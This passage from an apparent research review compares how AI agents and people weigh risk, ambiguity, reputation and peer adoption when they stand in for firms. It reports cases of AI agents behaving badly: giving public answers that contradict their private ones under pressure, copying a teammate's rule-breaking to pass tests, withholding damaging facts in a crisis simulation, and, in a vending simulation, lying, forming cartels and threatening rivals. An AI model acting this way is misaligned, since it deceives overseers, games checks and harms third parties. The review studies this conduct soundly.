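In another task, Li and colleagues had players draw cards from four decks without knowing the payoffs. Two decks paid well at first but lost money in the long run. All the models except GPT-4o reacted more strongly to penalties than people did. This doesn't necessarily show a greater aversion to losses, because penalties revealed which decks were bad, and players who responded strongly to them learned faster. All five models outscored the human players.

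What counts as a loss also depends on how somebody describes the choice. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models a safe option, a moderate risk and a high risk, all with the same average payoff. He described each situation either as an opportunity or as a threat. People typically take more risk when they feel they are losing. The models' reactions varied with the story:

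- In a sports final, they chose the riskiest strategy 86% of the time when their team was behind, and less than 1% of the time when the score was level.
- In a career change, the threat made them more cautious. They chose the safe option 87% of the time, compared with 42% when they read about an opportunity.
- In a business merger, the description made little difference, and no model ever chose the riskiest option.

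When Payne gave two of the models only the mathematics, without the story, the effect disappeared. The sports result may partly reflect good strategy, since a team 15 points behind with two minutes left has nothing to gain from playing safe. A decision to adopt software is probably most like the merger scenario, where the result suggests that business language makes models cautious. Still, an agent might judge the same software differently depending on whether the vendor said the firm was falling behind its competitors or promised it a chance to get ahead.

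### Unknown odds

The usual test of ambiguity aversion comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people bet on the known urn when red wins, and again when black wins. No belief about the unknown urn justifies both choices, because if fewer than half of its balls are red, more than half must be black. People who choose this way seem to dislike not knowing the odds.

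All four of the large models that Bini and colleagues tested gave the ambiguity-averse answer, avoiding unknown odds, in all 100 runs. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B did so despite showing no loss aversion. People are much less uniform. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (2022) cites a survey of 39 experiments in which slightly more than half of the participants, on average, were ambiguity-averse. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that attitudes to ambiguity differ widely from person to person.

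Smaller and newer models behaved similarly in *Sparks of Rationality*. Most of them almost always chose an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls over one with 50 balls of unknown colours. A version of Olmo3 7B appeared to be an exception, but it was mostly choosing by the order of the options. In the published example of this test, only red wins, so avoiding the unknown urn might be a reasonable response to the chance that whoever filled it had put in few red balls. Ellsberg's pair of questions rules out that explanation.

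Choosing the known urn every time doesn't show that models dislike ambiguity more strongly than people do. A model with only a slight preference for that urn will choose it 100 times out of 100 if its choices are consistent enough. To measure the strength of the preference, a researcher would have to lower the share of red balls in the known urn gradually, to 45%, then 40%, and see when the model switches to the other urn. Models may also have learned the expected answer, since Ellsberg's question is famous.

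Few studies test models and people on the same questions about unknown odds. Bini and colleagues and *Sparks of Rationality* both relied on earlier human results instead. Li and colleagues included 120 people in their card task, but it measured how fast players learn the odds more than how much they dislike not knowing them.

The evidence, though limited, contradicts the idea that AI agents adopt software readily because uncertainty bothers them less. But the urn questions state that the odds are unknown, while a software brochure leaves out the failure rate. An agent may not notice the omission, or may fill in an optimistic figure, so one that avoids every urn with unknown odds could still buy a program with an unknown chance of failure.

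### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less risk-averse than GPT-4o in both studies that compared them, although the difference in Dhaka was negligible. *Sparks of Rationality* suggests a reason. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3 4B took a gamble almost exactly when its average payoff was higher than the sure amount. Without reasoning, models often barely responded to the difference. A model that calculates averages will seem bolder than people when the risky option pays more on average. Reasoning is not the full explanation, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also bolder than people and is not a reasoning model. Differences in alignment training may also contribute.

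Willingness to accept risk also depends on the task, as Grok 4's reversal between the drone task and the others shows. The word "cautious" means different things in different studies. In the betting task it means staking few points, while in triage it means treating a patient as more urgent, which takes up staff and beds that others may need.

The two studies also gave the models different roles. Song and colleagues asked them to predict how particular people would choose, so GPT-4o's extreme caution may have reflected a mistaken belief about how cautious residents of Sydney or Dhaka are. Li and colleagues had the models play for themselves. Neither study shows how a model decides for a firm.

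Small changes in wording can also have large effects. When Song and colleagues switched the Nanjing prompts from English to Chinese, GPT-4o's r rose from 0.36 to 0.95, further from the human figure of 0.13. Their prompts also told the model to weigh expected income against "potential risks", which could have made it more cautious than a plain list of lotteries would.

Even so, the finding that AI models show little loss aversion has more support than any general claim about how they treat risk. Marks and Vollberg estimated low loss aversion in models from several companies, and *Sparks of Rationality* found almost none in small Qwen3 models with reasoning on. The main weakness of this evidence is that the gambles were hypothetical and small.

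### One model, many principals

A narrow spread matters even if models match people on average. Suppose 1,000 firms are considering the scheduling tool, and their managers' λ averages 2 but varies widely. Managers with a λ below 1.2 adopt the tool, and the others wait. If all the firms instead rely on an agent, none adopt the tool when the agent's λ is 2, and all adopt it when its λ is 1.1. The agent with a λ of 2 matches the average manager but still changes the outcome, because it replaces many different attitudes with one.

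Many firms would then get advice that doesn't suit them, because a company with large reserves and one a month from bankruptcy would receive the same recommendation. If the tool has a hidden flaw, all 1,000 firms would also suffer losses at once, whereas firms that adopt at different times can learn from one another's mistakes. Similarly, Marks and Vollberg note that the trading platform Robinhood now lets customers authorise AI agents to trade for them, and customers whose agents run on the same model might all buy or sell together.

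Uniform attitudes can also prevent a product from spreading. In Granovetter's imagined crowd, the riot grew because people's thresholds differed. If every firm's agent waited until 30% of similar firms had adopted the product, no firm would go first. In practice, firms use different models and give them different information, so their agents would not be this uniform.

Models tend to overreact to descriptions of how much risk the principal wants to take. In the foraging game, the predator caught people in 33% of rounds, agents with a risk-averse persona in 15%, and agents with a risk-seeking persona in 58%. In *Sparks of Rationality*, models told to act mildly afraid never gambled. A firm could instead set a numerical limit, such as rejecting any tool with more than a 5% chance of losing over $50,000. The agent would still have to estimate that chance, but it would not have to guess what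 the firm means by "cautious".

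## Do AI agents take reputational damage into account?

AI agents often change their answers when they are told that others will see or judge the choice. So they can take reputation into account, but it is unclear whether they give it as much weight as people do. Researchers have apparently not yet given people and agents the same decision with reputation at stake. Existing tests also differ in whose reputation is at stake, such as that of the character an agent plays, the company it represents, or the other agents it deals with.

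### How reputation changes what people choose

A mistake damages a manager's reputation less when other managers make it too. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market may therefore copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. This can be rational for the manager even though it is inefficient for society.

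A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Two finance managers at different firms decide, one after the other, whether to switch to the new accounting program. Half of all managers are competent. Competent managers all read the evidence the same way and are right 80% of the time, while the others guess. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows who is competent. The program is equally likely to be good or bad, and everyone eventually finds out which.

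The table shows the probability that an observer would assign to the second manager being competent when the first manager keeps the old program. The observer assumes that both managers acted on their own reading of the evidence.

| Second manager's choice | New program proves good | New program proves bad |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old program too | 46% | 65% |
| Switches alone | 53% | 13% |

A manager who switches alone gains little if she is right and ruins her reputation if she is wrong. If both managers had switched and failed, the observer would still give her a 46% chance of being competent. A manager who cared only about her reputation would switch alone only if she was at least 88% sure the program was good. A firm that stood to gain as much from a good program as it would lose from a bad one would want her to switch whenever she was more than 50% sure.

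In this example, agreeing with another manager is a sign of competence, because competent managers see the same evidence. Scharfstein and Stein thought managers would herd for the sake of reputation only under this condition. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment* that the condition is unnecessary except in degenerate cases, so this kind of herding could be more common than the original model implied.

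Managers also admit to making decisions to protect themselves. A manager makes a defensive decision when she chooses an option that is easier to justify over the one she thinks is best for the organisation. For example, she might hire consultants to endorse a plan she has already chosen, so that they can take the blame if it fails. The Max Planck Society's *Play it safe!* (2019) describes a survey of 950 managers in a public-sector organisation. About 80% said that at least one of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been defensive, and on average about a quarter of these decisions were. Managers who thought their team handled errors badly reported far more defensive decisions.

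These figures depend on what managers noticed and were willing to admit. *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 315 managers responded to scenarios. Defensive decisions increased when employees did not feel safe to speak up and their leader also seemed inauthentic. Artinger and colleagues put the cost of missed opportunities at 10.8% of the organisation's annual revenue, which they call a first estimate.

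Concern for reputation can also make people follow others less. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people sorted blurred images into categories with help from an AI system they knew was right 85% of the time. Everyone had a short video call at the end to learn whether they had won a bonus for accuracy. Half of them knew that the researcher would also use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer. This group took the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often and were less accurate, at 78.2% versus 80.9%. Almog calculates that they were replacing advice that was right 85% of the time with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time.

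In the earlier test, no money or job depended on what the researcher thought of the participants. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) repeated it with 450 freelancers who could win a better-paid second contract. When the evaluator could see how often they switched to the AI's answer, they switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% when the evaluator could not, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. This happened even though they knew the evaluator was supposed to consider only their future accuracy. Their worry about being judged for using AI was realistic, because when some of them later rated other workers, they penalised three extra uses of AI advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

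These experiments show that people will give up accuracy, and a chance of more pay, to look better to a stranger, but they don't show how AI agents choose. The workers avoided advice because relying on it looked like a lack of confidence, whereas Scharfstein and Stein's managers follow others to avoid looking incompetent.

### Why an agent without a career might not care

There is a simple argument that AI agents should ignore their own reputations:

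1. People protect their reputations because their income, jobs and relationships depend on what others think of them.
2. An AI agent has no income, job or lasting relationships to lose.
3. A decision maker with nothing to lose from a bad reputation gives it no weight.
4. Therefore, an AI agent gives its own reputation no weight.

The claim about people is only partly right, since Almog's online participants protected their image when nothing depended on it. The claim about agents is mostly right, but a firm embarrassed by a model's output can switch to a competitor's model, so developers have good reason to train their models to avoid such outputs.

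A language model may give weight to reputation even if it has nothing to lose, because its behaviour comes from its training. An agent that worked out its interests from scratch might not. Models learn from text in which people make excuses, shift blame and worry about what the boss will think. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, expects agents to respond to a group's approval much as people do, because models reproduce patterns in human text, including conformity, and developers train them to produce work that human evaluators prefer.

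This reply shows only that agents' lack of a career doesn't settle whether they care about their reputations. Even if the original argument were sound, it would apply to the agent's own reputation, not the principal's.

### When others can see the choice

A good way to test for concern about reputation is to vary only whether others can see a choice. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) did this with six models in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They told each model that it was in a meeting of 20 participants voting on whether to display bananas or apples in a room, that it privately preferred one fruit, and that several other participants preferred the other. In one version the ballot was secret, and in the other everyone would see how each participant voted.

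Four of the six models voted with the others more often when the ballot was public. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the public ballot, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. Only the small Llama 3.1 8B never conformed. Neither fruit is the right answer, so a wish to be correct probably doesn't explain the difference between the ballots. Bito and colleagues tested for that motive separately by telling the models that the other participants had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting. Five models conformed more then too, so most seem to respond both to what others know and to what others will see.

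Each condition ran 120 times, but five of the six models used settings that make their answers nearly identical from run to run. The results therefore show the direction of a model's tendency more reliably than its strength. No people took the same test, and a model may treat a sentence about a performance review as a cue to agree with the group.

In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) looked at more serious choices: whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a scientific manuscript. Two agents with different roles discussed the choice over five rounds. In each round, each agent gave a public answer and an off-the-record answer that the other agent would never see.

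With no added pressure, one agent's two answers supported different options only 2.8% of the time. The rate rose to 39.9% when the prompt gave that agent a reason to avoid open disagreement, such as a future grant application that depended on the partner. Under this pressure, it was above 90% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 9% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The gap almost disappeared when the added background supported the agent's own position, so the promise of confidentiality alone can't explain it.

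Some agents gave reputation or career risk as the reason. One publicly backed a promotion out of respect for its sponsor's influence, while saying off the record that the evidence was still insufficient. If a human manager did this, it would be a textbook defensive decision. But the agent was playing an employee, and the career it protected was that character's. The same model might behave differently as a purchasing agent with no sponsor or prospect of promotion. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues also warn against treating the off-the-record answer as what the model really believes.

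Telling agents they are being watched can also change how they write. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, a 2026 study of 100 debates between agents, found that agents used a more varied vocabulary when told someone was monitoring them and wrote more when told they had an audience. These changes in style do not show that reputation affects which option an agent picks.

### Accepting blame

Okada and colleagues come closest to directly comparing AI agents with people. In the second part of their foraging game, players worked in pairs. Each player picked a location, the pair went to the midpoint, and both shared the result equally. Each player then divided the credit for a success or the blame for a failure between the two. The researchers compared 764 people with 800 agents, all run on Llama 3.3 70B with personas that set their appetite for risk.

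On a scale from 0 to 1, the share of credit people took for successes was 0.081 higher than the share of blame they took for failures, compared with a gap of 0.031 for agents. People and agents both took more responsibility when they had chosen a riskier location than their partner. In people, this link was more than 50% stronger after a failure than after a success, while in agents it was about a quarter weaker after a failure. When a risk went wrong, the bolder person accepted more of the blame and the more cautious one deflected it, while agents did less of both.

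This measures how players assign blame, not how much they fear it. No audience was judging them, and they lost nothing by accepting responsibility. Agents' statements about blame also didn't reliably predict their choices. People who gave more weight to their partner's results were less biased in their own favour. This link was weaker in agents, and it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much the partners' choices differed. A principal therefore shouldn't assume that an agent that readily accepts blame will choose more carefully next time.

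### Protecting a company's name

In *Crisis-Bench* (Lin, Ran and colleagues, 2026), the reputation at stake is that of the company the model represents. Twelve models each managed 80 invented corporate crises, such as product defects and data leaks, with each crisis lasting seven simulated days. They wrote public statements and could also order recalls, pay compensation or fire executives. Another model, playing the public, scored each response. A formula converted the scores into a public trust rating, which started at 80 out of 100, and a share price, which started at $100.

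| | Final trust | Final share price | Costliness of remedies (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 74.2 | $64.21 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68.7 | $68.44 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0 | $57.01 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.1 | $45.27 | 6.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 43.4 | $42.43 | 5.9 |

GPT-5 mini kept the most trust but spent heavily on recalls and compensation. GPT-5.1 kept slightly less trust and ended with a higher share price. If the formula's value for trust is accurate, GPT-5 mini gave the company's reputation too much weight relative to money. Llama 4 Scout tended to deny responsibility and lost nearly half of its initial trust.

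These results have several limitations. Lin and colleagues chose the weights in the formula, and a different weight for trust could change the ranking. GPT-5 mini played the public and may have favoured its own style of apology. Lin and colleagues prompted every agent to maximise shareholder value and limit reputational harm, so the benchmark can't show whether agents would consider reputation unprompted. No human public-relations managers took part.

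The benchmark also rewards withholding damaging facts. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2 disclosed such facts early, and their companies' share prices fell. The simulation ends after a week, so a cover-up that would come out a month later counts as a success. Two models from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 series consistently refused the job on ethical grounds. Refusing to mislead the public doesn't show that a model is indifferent to a company's reputation, although Lin and colleagues see the refusals as a failure of alignment training.

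Simulations of company leaders provide little evidence so far about how agents weigh profit against exposure. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tests how models acting as chief executives move resources around a company. It warns of a "conservative default" in the models and leaves a comparison with practising executives to future work. In *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulation of a society with laws, company agents are prompted to maximise capital and to weigh possible future penalties against immediate benefits. Because the agents are told to consider penalties, their choices would be weak evidence of how much weight they give penalties by default.

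### Other agents' reputations

An agent that chooses suppliers also has to judge others' reputations. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, divided agents into groups with arbitrary names and had them share points over ten rounds. Agents favoured their own group mainly when they had seen its members favour one another. Chen then gave each agent a scripted history in which one member of its own group had always been stingy towards it and one outsider had always been generous.

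Of 15 OpenAI models, 11 gave more points to the generous outsider, putting the individual's record ahead of loyalty to the group. The four smallest models still favoured the member of their own group. This test hid group names, and when Chen showed them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o went back to slightly favouring their own group. If this carries over to purchasing, a capable agent should pay attention to a supplier's own record, but a label such as "preferred partner" might still sway it.

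Another test relates more closely to the agent's own reputation. When a member of the agent's group was caught cheating, the agent could give up one point to disavow that member publicly. On 14 of the 15 models, 96% to 100% of agents did so. All agents run on Claude Haiku 4.5 also did, but only 12% of those run on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and none of those run on Claude Opus 5.5.

Agents might pay to avoid guilt by association, or simply to express disapproval. When the rest of the group excused the cheater, the share of agents that paid fell to 44% with GPT-4.1 and 8% with OpenAI's o3. These agents seem to have followed the group's judgment, whereas an agent worried about its reputation among outsiders would have had more reason to distance itself from a group that excuses cheating.

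In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people who had helped someone or refused to. All but one considered it good to help someone with a good reputation and bad to refuse, but they disagreed about refusing to help someone with a bad reputation. Judging others this way doesn't require concern for one's own reputation, so a model could do well on such a test and still not care about its own.

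### Copying what a teammate got away with

Vaid's experiments test whether disapproval deters agents. Teams of agents worked on programming problems that they could pass only by breaking an explicit rule. Of the agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. That rose to 94% among agents who saw in the team's record that a teammate had broken it and that the work had been accepted, compared with 4% among those who saw only honest work.

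Agents copied the same violation less often when the record marked it as rejected, but rejection did not stop the copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 violations, and 34% of the agents that saw the record still broke the rule. An agent trying to look good to the reviewer should have avoided a violation the reviewer had just rejected.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, and both probably contribute. An accepted violation looks like permission, and any violation, even a rejected one, shows the agent a method that passes the test. Neither explanation requires agents to care about their reputation. Models differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule. Vaid tested no people, so the experiments can't show whether agents copy misconduct more readily than human colleagues would.

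### Two readings of a strong response to peers

Feng and colleagues found that agents generally give more weight than people do to how many peers have adopted something. This may be because the agents are indifferent to their reputation. People sometimes hold back from following others because it makes them look unsure of themselves, as Almog's workers did, and an agent without that worry can take the popular option. But the agents may instead be seeking protection from blame, like Scharfstein and Stein's managers, since a choice that most firms have made is hard to criticise.

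Feng and colleagues suggested a different link, that agents may have lower thresholds because they perceive less reputational damage. The threshold formula shows why this can't be the full explanation. The person in the earlier example had a resistance of 1.2 and gave friends' adoption a weight of 2, for a threshold of 0.6. Suppose 0.8 of her resistance is fear of blame for moving first, and this fear fades steadily to nothing as her friends adopt. Then 0.8 of the weight she gives to friends' adoption also comes from this fear. An agent without it would have a resistance of 0.4, a weight of 1.2 and a threshold of 0.33. It would adopt sooner than she does but respond less to each additional friend, whereas the agents in the experiments generally responded more.

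Bito and colleagues' results suggest that some models make choices that protect them from blame, at least when a prompt gives them colleagues and a performance review. The accounting-software experiment proposed earlier could show whether this explains which software they adopt, if researchers calculated the dollar value of peer use separately for each kind of blame. The invented figures below show how much more three decision makers would pay for a program if the share of firms using it were ten percentage points higher, depending on whom the trade press would name if the switch failed.

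| | Nobody named | Decision maker named | Firm named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to reputation | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Protects itself | $3,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Protects the firm | $3,000 | $3,000 | $6,000 |

All three decision makers would give up $4,000 on average, so they would look the same in an experiment that ignored blame. The amounts in the first column reflect information about the program from other firms' choices and any habit of following the majority.

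Agents should take the test twice, once playing a human manager with a career and once as an AI system acting for the firm. An agent that protects itself only when playing the manager is probably imitating people. Every version of the prompt should mention the press, even the one in which the press names nobody, so that the mention alone cannot cause a difference.

The extra $3,000 may be worth paying if the agent is protecting the firm and the firm's reputation is worth that much. But if the agent is protecting itself, the firm is spending that money to protect an agent that has nothing to lose.

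## How do AI agents decide when they stand in for a firm?

When AI agents stand in for firms, their readiness to adopt new technology depends mostly on the character the prompt gives them, so the simulations so far reveal little about how willing an agent is to adopt by default. In longer tests, where a model runs a whole company, most models do badly. Some fail by growing too aggressively and others by becoming too passive, so the losses don't show that agents in general give too little weight to cost or risk.

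### Automating quality control

In *Can LLMs Simulate Economic Agents?*, Qi, Guo and Qi (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini play the operations managers of 30 manufacturing firms. Each firm could buy a camera system that detects defects and does part of the quality inspectors' work. The firms decided in five rounds representing the years 2020 to 2028. Over that time, the system's price fell from $8,000 to $500 and its accuracy rose from 92% to 99%. Inspectors' wages rose from $18 to $28 an hour, and the share of competitors using the system grew from 5% to 55%.

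No firm adopted the system in the first round, and half had adopted it by the last. When asked for the most important factor in each decision, the agents most often named disruption to production during installation. Cost ranked lower. Qi and colleagues suggest that the agents put this kind of risk ahead of calculating costs and benefits. If so, they gave heavy weight to the trouble that comes with a new technology rather than discounting it.

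The prompt described a manager who is "cautious about new technology" and "worries about disruption to existing workflows". One of the most common answers repeated the second phrase almost word for word. The prompt also listed lost production during installation and other concerns, such as unreliable vendors. The worry about disruption was less dominant than it sounds, because its three most common versions account for only 33 of the 150 decisions.

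Two other persona prompts changed the outcome completely. Agents told to be perfectly rational and maximise profit had all adopted the system by the fourth round. Agents told that they were the risk-averse owners of a family business never adopted it, even when it cost $500 and more than half of their competitors had it. They had been instructed to adopt only after seeing others succeed, but their market data included only how many competitors had adopted the system, not how well it had worked for them.

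Qi and colleagues did not test an agent without a character, so their results can't show a default attitude. Showing one would require a prompt with only the firm's figures and the choice, and many more runs, because two runs of 20 firms with the same model, prompt and settings ended with 50% and 35% adoption. The simulation also can't separate the effect of price from that of competitors, because all the conditions became more favourable to adoption at the same time.

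A firm's description of itself as careful may have an all-or-nothing effect on its agent, as a remark about the budget did in the hotel bookings. It may make the agent refuse a useful system at almost any price.

### The reasons agents give

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 firms that could buy AI systems whose failures might cost them money. Alibaba's small model Qwen3 8B made the firms' decisions over 300 simulated days. By the end, 84% of firms used AI when they could insure against these losses, compared with 75% when they could not. During the simulation, the gap averaged 26 to 30 percentage points, so insurance mainly made firms adopt AI sooner.

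The agent standing in for one of these firms, a medium-sized financial company, seems to have followed its peers. It described its initial stance as cautious, then noted that most of the market already used AI and that waiting would leave it behind its competitors. It adopted AI for that reason, and chose an expensive vendor over cheaper ones because it cared more about safety than savings.

This explanation is weak evidence of what caused the decision. Yuan and colleagues turned off the model's ability to reason before answering, and the answer format lists the decision first, then a score, then the reason. If the model filled in the fields in that order, it wrote the reason after it had already decided.

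The model's answer was also only part of the decision. A firm adopted AI only if the model said yes and the model's score, between 0 and 1, cleared a threshold. Yuan and colleagues wrote the formula for this threshold by hand, and it lowers the threshold as neighbouring firms adopt. About halfway through the simulation, the threshold could be up to 0.15 lower for a firm with 60% of its neighbours using AI than for a firm with none. The model's score rose by only 0.013 to 0.027 when the share of neighbours using AI went from none to all. Much of the influence of competitors therefore probably came from the formula. The prompt also told the model what the threshold was, so a low threshold may have encouraged a yes, although the financial firm's explanation does not mention it.

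Another firm in the same simulation gave the opposite reason for adopting, saying that nobody else used AI yet, so moving early could give it a competitive edge. Each explanation is sensible on its own, but together they suggest that the model can justify adopting AI however many competitors already use it. A better way to find the cause is to repeat the financial firm's decision, changing only the share of competitors using AI. If the firm still adopts when that share is zero, competitors' use of AI was not the reason for its decision.

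### Saying one thing and choosing another

The same problem arises when researchers ask a model about its preferences. A stated preference is what a decision maker reports when asked, and a revealed preference is what its choices imply. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) measured both kinds of preference between relying on a human expert and on an algorithm in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*. A firm faces this choice whenever it considers replacing someone's judgment with software.

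In mid-2024, researchers asked eight models to rate their trust in an expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as diagnosing a disease or predicting stock prices. Every model gave the expert a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points. People in an earlier study also trusted the expert more in 77% of the tasks.

Then the models saw ten past predictions from the human and ten from the algorithm, with the actual outcomes, and had to bet $100 on one of the two predictors. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a perfect player would have bet on it half of the time. The models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks, and chose it 70% of the time when the task was predicting students' performance. When both predictors were called algorithms, the models as a group had no consistent preference between them,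 so the labels "human" and "algorithm" seem to have caused the difference.

People tend to make the opposite error. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015), whose experiment Bo and colleagues adapted, found that people avoid betting on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The older models were thus more willing than people to hand a task to software, sometimes with less accurate results.

This difference had mostly disappeared by January 2026, when Bo and colleagues repeated the tests with six models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Llama 4 families. The table shows how often models bet on the better predictor in a typical task, calculated from the study's regressions.

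| | Smaller models, 2024 | Larger models, 2024 | Smaller models, 2026 | Larger models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert is better | 31% | 68% | 93% | 96% |
| Algorithm is better | 78% | 97% | 98% | over 99% |

The newer models still did slightly better when the algorithm was the right choice, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Their average trust ratings for the algorithm and the expert were now nearly equal, and all six models rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. The mismatch between ratings and bets had shrunk and slightly reversed, so the models now favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets.

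The models gave their ratings without any information about performance, but placed their bets after seeing a track record. It is reasonable to trust doctors in general and still bet against one with a poor record, but that can't explain why the older models so often bet against experts with a good record. A likelier explanation is that models answer rating requests as people do in surveys, while a bet also tests whether they can compare two columns of predictions.

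A firm can't find out how its purchasing agent weighs disruption by asking the agent, because it might rate disruption as "very important" and still recommend every new program that saves a little money. The firm would learn more by giving the agent a series of choices in which disruption and savings vary.

### Running a whole company

In October 2025, Kazakhstan's national wealth fund appointed an AI system called SKAI as a voting director, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*.

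Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes an early test of AI as a chief executive. In 2024, 344 people and GPT-4o played a game based on the car industry. The people were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. Players made strategic decisions for each year and tried to maximise their company's market value without being fired by a virtual board. The researchers then compared GPT-4o with the two best students and the two best managers.

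GPT-4o did better on almost every measure while conditions were stable. It designed attractive products, controlled costs and pushed hard for growth and profit. But after shocks such as the COVID-19 market slump, the board fired GPT-4o sooner than any of the students. The best students had grown more carefully and stayed more flexible.

The bank managers underrated uncertainty too, and the board fired both them and GPT-4o sooner than the students, so the mistake isn't unique to AI. The result also doesn't show whether GPT-4o thought a slump was unlikely or saw the danger and accepted it. The game may not be a neutral test, since one of the researchers founded the company that designed it.

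Later tests use newer models and longer simulations. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gave each model $1 million and a software start-up to run for 500 days while the economy, customers' tastes and the competition kept changing. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished with more money than they started with, and only in their best runs. A program that followed fixed rules, without a language model, beat them all.

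The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 soon began cutting spending and preserving cash. Opus 4.8 tried many things early on, became passive once it had a reserve, and had no customers left by the middle of the simulation. Fable 5 kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run and retained a smaller but steady group of customers. At least some of these models were therefore too cautious, unlike GPT-4o in the car game.

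In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026), eleven models ran the finances of a lending company for 132 months of expansion and recession. Each month a model could bring the accounts up to date, try to raise money, or do nothing. New money took one to six months to arrive, so a model had to ask for it well before cash ran out. The company survived to the end in only 16% of runs, and a model with 9 billion parameters did much better than one with 397 billion. Survival was the task's main objective, so these failures probably reflect poor planning more than indifference to bankruptcy.

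*CEO Arena* (2026) had eight AI chief executives compete in one market and compared each with a standard strategy running the same company. Most of the agents earned less on average than the standard strategy. Some agents' gains came with losses for the market as a whole. An agent that considers only its own company's results has no reason to avoid such losses.

An agent that ignores harm to others can also hurt the firm it represents. Gizmodo reports that Claude Opus 5 made more money than any other model in a simulated vending business run by Andon Labs, but it also lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. A real company that did this could face lawsuits and lose customers. Some of the profit may also be an artefact of the simulation. A language model plays the suppliers in Andon Labs' vending tests, and Chen and colleagues point out that these suppliers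 can reward promises no real supplier would believe.

### What managers worry about

Real managers have reasons to hesitate that may not apply to an agent. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 2,000 managers in the United States and the United Kingdom. In this study, people had to make decisions about AI as a new technology. Each manager watched a two-minute video presenting either evidence that AI replaces workers, evidence that it raises productivity, or neutral facts about AI companies.

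The video about job losses reduced managers' intention to adopt AI in their teams by 0.40 standard deviations, and their willingness to argue for it at work by 0.44. About two thirds of the managers who saw it scored below the average of those who saw the neutral video. The productivity video had no clear effect on average, probably because most of these managers already thought well of AI. These results measure intentions, and managers' actual decisions may differ.

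There is only weak evidence that managers planned to adopt less AI to protect their staff or their own positions. After the video about job losses, they also planned to hire fewer people (a fall of 0.2 standard deviations), and they were no more willing to argue for hiring over layoffs. Lower expectations of AI's benefits accounted for nearly 40% of the fall in intended adoption, and greater perceived risks for another 30%. Merritt and colleagues speculate that a general sense of uncertainty may explain why managers reduced their plans for both AI adoption and hiring.

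Nobody seems to have given AI agents the same information and the same questions. The closest evidence comes from the quality-control simulation, where agents told to maximise profit cut their inspection staff by 40% on average, compared with 10% for the cautious managers. Part of this difference arose because only half of the cautious managers adopted. The rest of the difference may again be due to the persona.

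An agent with no job to lose could still serve the firm better than a manager who resists a useful change. Merritt and colleagues cite a study of football factories in Pakistan (Atkin and colleagues, 2017), where workers misled the owners about a money-saving technology and few factories adopted it. An agent has no such motive, but it may miss costs that managers know about from experience. For example, a manager may know that a senior inspector catches faults no camera can see.

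Suppose two factories are considering the camera system. The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars. The manager's personal cost is what she would lose by running a smaller department.

| | Factory A | Factory B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings on wages minus the cost of the system | 40 | 40 |
| Missed faults and lost experience | −20 | −50 |
| **Result for the firm** | **20** | **−10** |
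| Manager's personal cost | −25 | −25 |
| **Result as the manager sees it** | **−5** | **−35** |

The manager rejects the system in both factories, which is a mistake in A but the right decision in B. An agent given only the wages and the price accepts it in both, which is right only in A, so neither is better in general. In factories like B, a manager acting out of self-interest can accidentally protect the firm from a mistake that an agent would make because it lacked information.

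An agent that also knew about the missed faults and lost experience would choose correctly both times. It would have to get that information from the people who do the work, and some of them, like the workers in Pakistan, have reason to exaggerate. The firm could check their estimates by running the cameras alongside the inspectors for a month and counting the faults each misses.

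## How could training produce such differences?

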